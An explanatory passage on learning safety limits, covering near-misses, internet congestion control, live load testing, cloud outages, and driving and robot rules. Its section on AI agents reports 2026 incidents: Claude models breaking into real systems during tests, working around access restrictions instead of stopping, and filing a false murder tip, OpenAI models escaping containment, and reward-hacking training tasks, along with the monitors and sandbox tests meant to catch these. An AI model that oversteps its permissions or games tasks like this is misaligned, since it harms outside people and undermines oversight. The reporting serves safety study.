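Rasmussen explains how an organisation's behaviour can drift towards the boundary even if nobody reinterprets a warning. Hazardous systems usually have several independent defences, so someone can weaken one to save time or money with no visible effect. How far one person can safely go then depends on which defences other people have already weakened. For example, a robotaxi's safety monitor may pay less attention because the automatic brakes work so well, while engineers make the brakes less sensitive because a monitor is there. Each change looks harmless until the car needs both defences at once. Rasmussen recommends making the boundary visible and letting people practise near it, rather than widening safety margins, which people tend to use up. A later simulation,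 *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift, which shows that the pressures Rasmussen described are enough to cause it in principle.

Both accounts suggest a way the learning loop could fail. An operator who sees near-misses but no accidents may wrongly conclude that the limit was too cautious and relax it.

### What makes a near-miss informative

A near-miss is most informative when it shares a cause with the harm the operator fears. One way the operator can check this is by asking what would have had to be different for someone to get hurt. When a car drives past a stopped school bus, the only difference may be a child stepping out a moment earlier, whereas a car that stops half a metre too far from the kerb would hurt someone only after a long list of unlikely events. The operator should also ask what prevented the harm. If an independent emergency brake stopped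 the car, the event is evidence that the main software has a fault and that the brake works. If the child stood still only because they happened to be looking at a phone, the event is evidence only of the fault.

The operator also has to detect near-misses reliably. Suppose a fleet has 100 near-misses a month and its sensors catch 50 of them. If better sensors catch 90, the recorded number rises by 80%, although the cars are no more dangerous. It is more worrying if the recorded number falls while the danger grows. This could happen because a software update that makes the cars worse at seeing cyclists may also make them worse at recording near-misses with cyclists. An independent source, such as a roadside camera or the cameras on a school bus, helps to reveal this.

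Finally, judging how well near-misses predict harm requires counting all of them, including those that led to nothing. Tinsley writes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near-misses. This is a good reason to take near-misses seriously, but it doesn't show how often a near-miss leads to a disaster, because investigators usually start from the disaster and look back.

Suppose that ten cars in a fleet of 1,000 have a serious crash, and that eight of the ten had a near-miss in the previous month. Whether near-misses predict crashes in this fleet depends on how many of the other cars also had a near-miss. If 800 of the 1,000 cars had one that month, the crash rate was 1% both for those cars and for the rest. If only 80 had one, their crash rate was 10%, compared with about 0.2% for the rest, and the operator should take those 80 cars off the road.

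## Finding the capacity of software under live traffic

The safety limit of a network or service is its capacity, the amount of traffic it can carry before it drops data, slows down badly or returns errors. Exceeding capacity usually does little harm, so engineers can search for the limit deliberately while real users are connected. A computer sending a large file over the internet is designed to do this and can exceed the limit about a dozen times a minute, whereas a robotaxi company may wait months for enough near-misses to judge a fault.

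### How a sender finds its speed

Data crosses the internet in packets, and the receiver acknowledges each one that arrives. The sender's window limits how many packets it may have on the way at once. The right size depends on the slowest link along the route and on everyone else using it, so the sender can't know it in advance. Under the classic rule, the sender adds one packet to the window after every round trip without a loss, and halves the window when a packet goes missing.

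Suppose a route can hold 100 packets and the window is 50. After 50 round trips without a loss, the window reaches 100. On the next trip the sender tries 101, the network drops a packet, and the sender resends it and cuts the window back to 50. The window rises steadily from 50 to 100 in each cycle, so it averages about 75. The sender loses about one packet in 3,900, and if a round trip takes a tenth of a second, it crosses the limit roughly every five seconds.

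This exposure never ends, because the limit keeps changing. If other people start downloads and the sender's share of the route falls to 60 packets, the sender detects the drop almost at once from the next loss. If those downloads stop, it finds the spare capacity by gradually sending more. This method leaves about a quarter of the capacity unused in this example, and it recovers slowly on fast routes. On a route with room for 10,000 packets, recovering from one loss would take 5,000 round trips, or more than eight minutes.

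Engineers adopted the rule after the internet had failed without it. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) describes a "congestion collapse" in October 1986, when the data rate between two sites 400 yards apart in Berkeley fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Senders were resending packets that the network had delayed or dropped, which added to the congestion. According to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*, the internet then had 10,000 users, and the solution Jacobson co-authored is still in use.

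Later schemes try to detect the limit before crossing it. When a route is nearly full, packets queue at the busiest point, so round trips get longer before the network drops anything. This growing delay is a useful near-miss because it has the same cause as the loss that would follow. *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* credits Brakmo and Peterson with using delay as a signal in 1994, which was controversial at the time, and names Google's BBR as a descendant. BBR estimates the route's delivery rate and its round-trip time without a queue, then tries to send at that delivery rate. It still speeds up briefly on occasion to check for spare capacity.

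### Testing a data centre with its own users

In *Kraken* (2016), Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues describe how Facebook searched for the limits of whole data centres. Their system, also called Kraken, sent more and more of the site's real users to one part of the network until the service there began to suffer. It had been running for three years on a site with 1.7 billion users. The search is a feedback loop:

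1. Kraken changes the weights that divide requests among regions, clusters and servers, so that the cluster under test gets a larger share.
2. The shift takes about two minutes to show its effect.
3. Every five minutes, Kraken checks the cluster's health and decides on the next shift.
4. While the cluster is healthy, the load goes up in steps of around 15%. As a measurement approaches its threshold, the steps shrink to as little as 1%.
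5. The test stops when any measurement reaches its threshold.

The two main measurements were the share of requests that ended in a fatal error and the 99th percentile response time, the time within which the servers answer 99% of requests. The team later added others, including queueing delay and how hard the cache machines were working. They set the thresholds to stop a test before the cluster became unhealthy, so a successful test comes close to the limit without crossing it.

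Suppose a cluster reaches its threshold at 150% of its normal load. Three large steps raise the load to 145%, and five small ones raise it to 150%, taking 40 minutes in total. A fourth large step would instead raise it to 160% and give users a slow or broken page.

Small steps matter most near the limit, because delay rises more steeply there. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time to answer a request is the time on an idle server divided by (1 − utilisation), where utilisation is the share of time the server is busy. A request that takes 10 milliseconds on an idle server takes an average of 20 at 50% utilisation, 100 at 90% and 1,000 at 99%. Going from 90% to 91% adds 11 milliseconds, but going from 98% to 99% adds 500.

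Increasing traffic in large steps can also make a cluster's capacity look lower than it would after a slower increase. Facebook's servers kept frequently used data in caches, and a sudden rush of new users would request data that the caches didn't yet hold.

### Why real traffic

Any model Facebook used to calculate the limit would soon have gone out of date, because users' behaviour and the software changed constantly, sometimes several times a day. Replaying recorded requests on a copy of the service can miss a bottleneck. If the recording includes someone posting a message, the test must not post it again, so engineers replace that part of the system with a dummy. The test then puts no load on the real part, even if the bottleneck is there.

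*ShadowReader* describes this kind of trouble at the car-shopping site Edmunds. The site's load tests used random samples of real web addresses but failed to reproduce a memory leak, a fault that makes software use more and more memory the longer it runs. Frequent releases had hidden the leak, presumably because each one restarted the software. The leak was noticed in December, when the company paused releases to keep the site stable over the holidays.

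Testing with live traffic can hurt users. *Test Plan Generation for Live Testing of Cloud Services* (2025) calls this interference the main challenge of live testing. The risk also rules out some efficient searches. *Load Testing for Machine Learning Model Serving Systems at Scale* (2026) describes a binary search, which tests the middle of a range and discards half of it. Between 0 and 1,000 requests per second, this finds the limit to within 10 in about seven tests. However, if the limit is 400, the first test, at 500, overloads the service. Kraken instead approaches the limit from below, as SafeOpt does with a drone, but Kraken has no formal guarantee.

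According to *Kraken*, early tests stopped at about 70% of theoretical capacity, and later ones routinely exceeded 90%. Facebook put the gain at 20% more requests on the same hardware. The tests located bottlenecks, which engineers then had to remove. In one test, a cluster reached 75% against a target of 93% because its servers spent more and more time waiting for the cache. Unlike Waymo, which can't check a fix by sending more cars past school buses, Facebook's engineers can check one by running the test again.

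As the practice spread, *How LinkedIn determines the capacity limits of its services using live traffic* (Xia and Rao, 2017) described a similar approach. Facebook's *Live Traffic Load-Testing* gives a later figure of 80,000 tests a day across hundreds of services.

### Staged releases and error budgets

Each new version of the software can change the limit, so engineers often use a staged release, in which a change goes to a small share of users first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Waymo also installed its school bus hotfix gradually. Many teams combine staged releases with an error budget, an agreed amount of failure that they allow when making changes. If they use it up, they stop risky releases until the service has recovered.

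Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and promises that 99.9% will succeed over 30 days. Its error budget is 0.1% of 300 million requests, or 300,000 failures. A new version fails on 2% of the requests it handles. If engineers release it to 1% of users and withdraw it after an hour, it causes about 83 failures, which is less than 0.03% of the budget. If they release it to everyone and nobody notices the problem for 12 hours, it causes 100,000 failures and uses a third of the budget. A complete outage would use the whole budget in 43 minutes.

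The first stage can easily detect a 2% failure rate, but not a rare fault. An hour at 1% of traffic is about 4,200 requests, so by the 3/*n* rule, an hour without failures shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.07%. The stage also tests the change only under that hour's conditions.

### The Exchange Online outage

Microsoft discovered a capacity limit by accident on 12 November 2026, when most users of Exchange Online, its email service for organisations, lost access to their mailboxes. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists police departments, schools and governments among those affected.

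The trouble began with a software change that Microsoft started to roll out in July to the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, who traced the defect to contention for a lock, which lets only one task at a time use a shared resource. More tasks competed for the lock on servers with more processor cores. Microsoft missed the problem because it had run its load tests on servers with fewer cores. The change then ran worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble.

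Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that exposed the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat service Teams had moved to the Exchange gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft considered this combination normal, and without the defect it would have caused no disruption. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, so each remaining server carried about 16% more traffic than usual before the Teams traffic arrived.

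When servers stopped responding, the system automatically sent their traffic to the others. This is dangerous because the extra traffic can overload the servers that still work. In a hypothetical example, ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second, and they share a total load of 850, or 85 each. If one fails, the other nine can handle the load at about 94 each. If a second fails, the remaining eight get about 106 each, so they fail too.

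Infoblox measured the collapse from outside. Within 14 minutes, traffic had fallen by more than 50% at half of the 32 locations that lost service. After an hour, Exchange traffic was down 84%. Microsoft had divided its network into partitions to contain such failures, but the overload spread through them.

Undoing the damage took far longer. Companies usually reverse a bad change by restoring the previous version or switching off a feature. Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*, quotes Lamanna as saying that these methods couldn't quickly revert code that was several months old. Engineers had to write an update. Meanwhile, every server that restarted received a flood of waiting requests and stopped responding again.

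Researchers call this a metastable failure, in which the backlog keeps a service down after the original cause has gone. Infoblox found that connection attempts rose as much as 68% above the expected level as email programs and phones kept retrying. At that rate, a service that normally runs at 60% of its capacity would be just over its limit. The senders of 1986 had the same problem, and the classic rule fixed it by making each sender slow down after a loss.

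Engineers finally took large groups of servers out of service, often more than half of a region at once, and updated and restarted them before letting traffic back in. Exchange traffic began to recover nearly 18 hours after the collapse. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) reports that Microsoft counted nearly 24 hours of disruption. Under the 99.9% target above, a complete outage of 18 hours would use up 25 months of error budget.

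A staged release could have caught this defect only if one of the stages had included a comparable load. A test like Kraken's might have caught it, because it would have raised the traffic on a few production servers, which had the right number of cores, and stopped when they slowed down. That assumes the servers would have slowed down noticeably before they stopped responding.

### Changes that reach everyone at once

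Some changes go to a whole network at once instead of in stages. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, uses a file of features to tell human visitors from automated ones. It sent a new version of this file to its entire network every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly. The file normally had about 60 features, and the software that read it had a limit of 200. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries, which took it past the limit and crashed the software (Cloudflare, 2025).

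An automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors, but engineers took about two hours to diagnose it. Part of the database still produced good files, so the network kept recovering and failing, which made them suspect an attack. They restored most traffic about three hours after the errors began. A backlog of people trying to log in then overloaded the customer dashboard.

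Google had a similar failure on 12 June 2025. According to the company's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), new code had gone out region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the rollout because only a particular policy change could trigger it. When that change came, it reached every region within seconds. Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty part everywhere within 40, according to a further part of the report reproduced by Ventrata, a ticketing company. In some large regions, the restarting software then overloaded the database it depended on.

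| Outage | How the failure spread | Time to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2025 | Policy data reached every region within seconds | 40 minutes to switch off the fault, longer for full recovery in some regions |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A file went to the whole network every few minutes | About 3 hours for most traffic |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Overload passed from server to server in under 2 hours | Nearly 18 hours before recovery began |

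Cloudflare's first corrections did not prevent another failure on 5 December 2025, when, by the company's account, its network stopped serving 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. The company then put other work aside for a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small". In February 2026, during this work, a cleanup job mistakenly withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses, Haranas reports, causing a six-hour disruption. By May, Cloudflare had finished the programme, which included safer configuration changes, and said the work would have avoided the November and December outages. The February failure suggests that preventing a new fault is much harder than preventing a repeat.

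### Where overload stops being cheap

*Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* (Hochstein, 2026) lists overload as one of three areas that account for most major cloud incidents. Yet Facebook could approach the same limit thousands of times a day. Its Kraken tests differ from a cascading failure mainly in what happens after the first sign of trouble. Kraken stops raising the load when a cluster slows down, and the traffic can go back to where it came from. In a cascade, automatic redistribution moves a failed server's load to the servers that are still working, and clients that retry their requests add more. Each step also happens before anyone has seen the result of the last one, whereas Kraken waits five minutes between steps.

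A service also needs somewhere else to send its traffic. During Microsoft's outage, Teams moved to other gateways and mostly kept working, but Exchange had no alternative. A service with no alternative can do less work for each user. *HiLO* (2026) describes a system that does this automatically as load rises. In January 2026, traffic at one North American data centre reached 1.93 times its usual peak and stayed too high for another three hours, but the quality of the results remained within its targets.

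These methods don't help much when crossing the limit does permanent damage. A sender can resend a lost packet, but an AI agent may delete files for good, and a robot can't undo a collision. A staged release to 40 cars in a fleet of 4,000 exposes fewer people to a fault, but each of those cars can still hurt someone just as badly. An error budget of 0.1% would allow a fleet to pass three of every 3,000 stopped school buses, and any of those passes could kill a child.

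Physical faults may also lack the early warning that Kraken's stopping rule relies on. A busy server usually slows down before it fails, so engineers can set a threshold on the delay. But a car that doesn't recognise a stopped school bus may drive normally until it passes one.

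## AI agents whose permissions were tightened after incidents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks through tools, such as a web browser or a command line. When a chatbot gives bad advice, a person can decide not to follow it, but an agent can send a message or delete a file itself. Its safety limits therefore consist partly of permissions, which determine which tools it may use, which files and websites it can reach, and when it has to ask someone first.

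An agent repairing a shop's website might be free to read the code, have to ask before changing it, and have no access to the customer database. Engineers can enforce such limits by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, or write them into its instructions and rely on it to obey. Permissions alone don't keep an agent within safe limits, because one that may fill in web forms can use them to order a part or to accuse someone of a crime.

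During 2026 two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, restricted their own agents several times after tests had affected real computer systems.

### Tests that reached the real internet

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can break into computers, usually on a simulated network. They switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking so that they can measure the model's full ability. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth, from January. The same outside company had built all the tests, and an error in the set-up had left them open to the internet. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

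The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its test of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

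Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both the tests and the model. Claude may have explained away signs that the internet was real, and it was willing to cause harm to solve the puzzle. But the instructions it was given were false, and in one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website. The company also admits that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside testers. It had relied mainly on each test's set-up to contain the model.

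Anthropic paused these tests and resumed them with new rules for itself and its partners:

- Tests have no internet access by default, and testers check the isolation before each evaluation.
- A monitor watches the agent during the run. Anthropic's own version blocks an attempt to escape before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.
- Instructions tell the agent not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is no internet. If a connection exists by mistake, the order still applies, but the false statement could lead the agent to treat real websites as part of the simulation.
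- Testers confirm that the task can be solved, because agents that can't finish a task often look for another way to do it.

Anthropic's monitor is a safety filter like the Blocker in the Atari study. A model trained with such a filter and rewarded for finishing tasks may learn to avoid the filter, as the software did in Road Runner. Anthropic modified the training version to avoid encouraging this, but does not explain how.

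Under the rules, the model should also try to escape from the sandbox before an evaluation, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. This could reveal a gap, but failed attempts don't rule one out. By the 3/*n* rule, 1,000 failed attempts are still compatible with a success rate of 0.3%, which would mean about 15 escapes in an evaluation with 5,000 runs.

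Restricting access does not change what the model tends to do. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks contributed to the incidents, because some of them reward cheating. Its researchers trained a model on 80 such tasks, then tested it in simulated scenarios based partly on the summer's incidents at several organisations, with a second language model faking the result of every action. The trained model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other simulated systems, while a copy without this training and several public models misbehaved less. This shows that such training can produce the behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents.

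The company had already tried to remove flawed tasks. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use. But human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so some flawed tasks stayed in training longer.

### Actions on ordinary websites

Problems outside cybersecurity tests led to a broader restriction in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action:

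- Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have.
- It reached data that required a fee or an access token.
- It got around limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic judged that the known cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the report leaves out the organisations' names and many details, partly at their request.

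In most of these incidents, Claude could not complete a task and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This fault is hard to correct because persistence also makes an agent useful. A programmer wants an agent to try a second method when the first fails, but not when the first failed because someone had denied the agent access.

Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, reports that Anthropic found the cases in a review that began in July. The company then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can control its agents. It is also changing how it trains them.

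The August rules covered cybersecurity tests and some of the riskier training, so they were too narrow for this problem. That doesn't mean they failed where they did apply. The one case with a publicly known date, a false tip to the police, happened before Anthropic introduced them.

### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through randomly selected web pages, inventing an example task for each and carrying it out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, leaving the name and contact details blank. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes part of the message: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area."

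The police first learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the records of the website, which had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

This was a crossing, because Claude gave false information to the police, and also a near-miss, because the tip could have misled a murder investigation. A spam filter unrelated to Anthropic prevented the harm, so the event is evidence that the filter worked but not that the agent was safe. If the tip had reached a detective, the police could have spent almost 12 weeks pursuing it before learning that the witness did not exist.

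Slow detection also lets incidents repeat. If agents on the same task had submitted one false report a week, another 11 would have followed before the police heard about the first. The police could not have warned Anthropic, because they had no reason to suspect that a machine had sent the anonymous message.

*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports the police department's complaint that for months nobody had told it what had happened. The department also said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information.

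To find such an event, someone has to search an enormous number of transcripts, the records of what agents did. Before August, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from its evaluations, after the runs had finished. If a company reviews 5% of its transcripts, a single false tip has a 5% chance of being in the sample.

Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. That scan left out some transcripts, including the one with the January break-in, which the company found only in August while collecting records for an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as severe. It could still have missed something, because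 it relied on a Claude model to recognise misconduct by other Claude models, and they may have the same blind spots.

Disclosure can also speed up detection. Anthropic began looking for break-ins after OpenAI reported one of its own. In August, Meta disclosed that an unfinished model had hacked an outside system because a testing company had made a set-up mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Companies that share testers and methods can find faults in their own tests by reading about faults in other companies' tests.

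### OpenAI's pauses and new rules

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how models in an internal cybersecurity test got past the controls that isolated them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models had no instructions to target Hugging Face.

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered this a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. Just over a month later, a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

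During that second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing this kind of training. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls the safety case an aspiration, because each new level of ability can bring unpredicted behaviour.

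OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the rules that followed:

- Frontier training has no live internet access. The strongest models continually test the containment.
- If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, its work stops automatically, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports.
- A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
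- A model has to pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

Thirty-five seconds is fast for a person, but a thousand agents that each take one action a second can take 35,000 more actions before the last one stops. The 35 seconds are counted from the stop order, so they exclude the time before anyone notices the problem, which was more than 11 weeks with the false tip. A filter avoids this delay if it recognises the danger and blocks the action before it takes effect. An emergency stop limits the damage when the filter fails.

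Cutting off agents' internet access works even before anyone understands why they misbehaved, as closing the freeways did for Waymo. But it has the same drawback, because an agent that never visits a live website during training and testing provides no direct evidence of how it would behave on one. Unless developers find a substitute, they may first get that evidence when customers use the agent.

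### What users allow coding agents to do

Ordinary users set the limits on their own agents and tend to loosen them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users could avoid these requests by setting up a sandbox, which takes work, or by turning them off, which is usually unsafe.

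Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, analysed millions of interactions with its agents. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does before it returns control to the user.

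These two changes are compatible, because users who approve each action can refuse a bad one and so rarely need to interrupt, while users who let the agent run have to watch it and step in. Experienced users therefore seem to have changed how they supervise, though the figures don't show whether the new method catches as many mistakes. More interruptions could mean that users have learned to recognise trouble, that they give the agent harder work, or that it makes more mistakes when nobody checks each step.

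Anthropic describes the rise in automatic approval as a gradual build-up of trust, but adds that some of it may come from users changing the default settings to give the agent more independence once they know what it can do. People who reach 750 sessions are also unlikely to be typical, because those who had a bad experience early on may have left. Even a user who has seen no serious mistake in 750 sessions has limited evidence, since by the 3/*n* rule the agent could still make one as often as once every 250 sessions.

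The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic concluded that users give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. That may be true of agents' ability to finish tasks, but the incidents later that year showed that an agent with this ability can still ignore limits to finish one.

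Human approval may not be much of a safeguard even when an agent asks for it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of requests. Most requests are probably harmless, but people who see hundreds of them also stop reading. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are dangerous. A user who approves 97% refuses 30, which could include all the dangerous requests or none of them, so you can't tell from the approval rate alone whether the user is paying attention. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites a rate of 93% and also questions whether human approval offers much protection.

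In auto mode, software decides which actions may go ahead. Anthropic found that this matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and made it the default on several of its plans. But if most people approve almost everything, manual review is easy to outperform. Business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although the busiest programmers may have adopted it first.

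Human and software reviewers make different mistakes. A tired programmer might approve a dangerous command one day and refuse it the next. If the software has a gap, it may approve that command for every user until someone fixes the gap, just as every Waymo car had the same fault around school buses.

### The dispute over gradual release

OpenAI has long defended "iterative deployment", in which it releases increasingly capable systems in steps and learns from how people use them. It argues that no test can anticipate everything people will do with a system, and that problems are easier to correct while systems are still fairly weak. The company now recommends a similar approach to law, starting with basic safeguards and adding stricter rules as governments gain experience. Anthropic's study of autonomy supports part of the argument for iterative deployment, since it found that tests of what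 a model can do don't fully show how much freedom people give it.

Critics object that people outside the company bear the risk without having agreed to it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, argued in its 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions for everyone. Van de Poel's conditions for experiments with technology support a similar objection, because they require that the people affected have some influence and can withdraw. The family of a murder victim in Philadelphia could not withdraw from Anthropic's test, and no public body decided on their behalf. In August the federal review of new models was still voluntary, and lawmakers were only preparing a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI.

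The 2026 incidents support both sides to some extent. A test designer probably wouldn't have thought of a website for murder tips, so contact with the real web revealed something new. But Claude would probably have filled in the form on a saved copy of the page too, and then no false tip would have reached the police. The test therefore probably failed van de Poel's condition that there be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge. The case for gradual release is stronger when the failure depends on how real people react, for example when users stop reading requests for approval, because a saved web page can't reproduce that.

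The incidents also happened before release or during internal use, so releasing a model slowly to customers would not have prevented them. The companies have since accepted some of the criticism. Anthropic wants the industry to adopt a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate its pace as soon as possible, and OpenAI wants safety documentation to be a condition of further training. Both companies leave open how much say outsiders should have.

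Permissions could take account of who bears the risk. An agent could work freely on a copy of the user's own project, where the user benefits from its speed, suffers the consequences of most mistakes and can undo them. It would need approval before sending a form, message or payment to anyone else. Users would then see fewer approval requests and might read them more carefully. Outsiders would still face some risk, because a fault in the finished software could harm the people who use it.

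## Fixed cautious limits set in advance

Requiring an AI agent to ask before it contacts an outsider is an example of a conservative prior. The operator assumes that such contact could do harm and doesn't wait for an incident to confirm it. A limit like this works from the first day, when a system that learns its limits in use would know least. If the limit is correct and the system respects it, there is no exposure to the harm it is meant to prevent.

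People can also inspect a written limit before the machine starts work. For example, Waymo's original fault was that its software gave priority to clearing the way. A rule that put waiting for a stopped school bus above every other aim would probably have prevented that fault, and a reviewer could have checked the rule without sending a car past a bus.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who work at the self-driving technology company Mobileye, argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that evidence from driving arrives too slowly to replace such rules. Their target is one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers. They estimate that testing this would take about 30 billion miles for each new version of the planning software; the 3/*n* rule gives about 90 billion. They also doubt that human takeovers are a good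 guide to rare, difficult accidents.

### A formula for following distance

Their alternative is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules based on the legal duty to take reasonable care. The rules are meant to keep a car from ever causing an accident. They don't guarantee that it will never be in one, since a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop others from hitting it.

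The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. The minimum safe gap is

*d* = *v*₁ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*₁ + ρ*a*)² ÷ (2*b*₁) − *v*₂² ÷ (2*b*₂)

where

- *d* is the distance between the two cars, from bumper to bumper
- *v*₁ is the speed of the car behind, and *v*₂ the speed of the car in front
- ρ is the response time of the car behind
- *a* is the most that the car behind may accelerate during that time
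- *b*₁ is the least that it will brake afterwards
- *b*₂ is the most that the car in front will brake.

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

The formula describes a worst case in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can while the car behind is still speeding up. The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the car in front covers before it stops.

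Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). The response time is 0.5 seconds, and the car behind may accelerate by 2 m/s² during it. It then brakes by at least 4 m/s², while the car in front brakes by at most 8 m/s². The gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

If the gap becomes too short, the car behind must brake at a rate of at least *b*₁ once its response time is over, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the one in front, as long as the assumed values hold and nobody reverses. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. Researchers still build on RSS, as in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026).

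### How much depends on the assumed values

The proof does not show which values to assume, and the choice makes a large difference. The last column of this table shows how many cars a lane could carry if each were 5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap.

| Change to the example | Minimum gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 m | 1,590 |
| The car behind brakes by at least 6 m/s² | 22 m | 2,670 |
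| The response time is 1 second | 57 m | 1,170 |
| The car in front can brake by 10 m/s² | 45 m | 1,430 |
| The car in front can stop instantly | 65 m | 1,020 |

Raising the minimum braking from 4 to 6 m/s² almost halves the gap the formula requires, to 22 metres. But if a car keeps that gap and worn tyres limit its braking to 4 m/s², in the worst case it hits the stationary car in front at about 12 metres per second, or 44 kilometres per hour.

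Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a car can't know how hard the one in front will brake. They want regulators to set reasonable values for this, with different ones for wet or icy roads. *SafeCast* (2025), which predicts the movements of nearby vehicles, instead estimates the values from how those vehicles have been driving, partly to avoid excessive caution. The limit then depends on data again, and because ordinary traffic includes few emergency stops, the estimate could easily be too low for emergency braking.

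### Contact limits for collaborative robots

Collaborative robots work beside people without a fence, so some contact is likely. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that allows contact if the force and pressure stay below a limit for each part of the body. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the specification covers this kind of work, which the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, did not.

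According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 includes the contact limits unchanged. The revision no longer treats robots themselves as collaborative, only particular applications, because the same arm may be harmless with a rubber gripper and dangerous with a blade.

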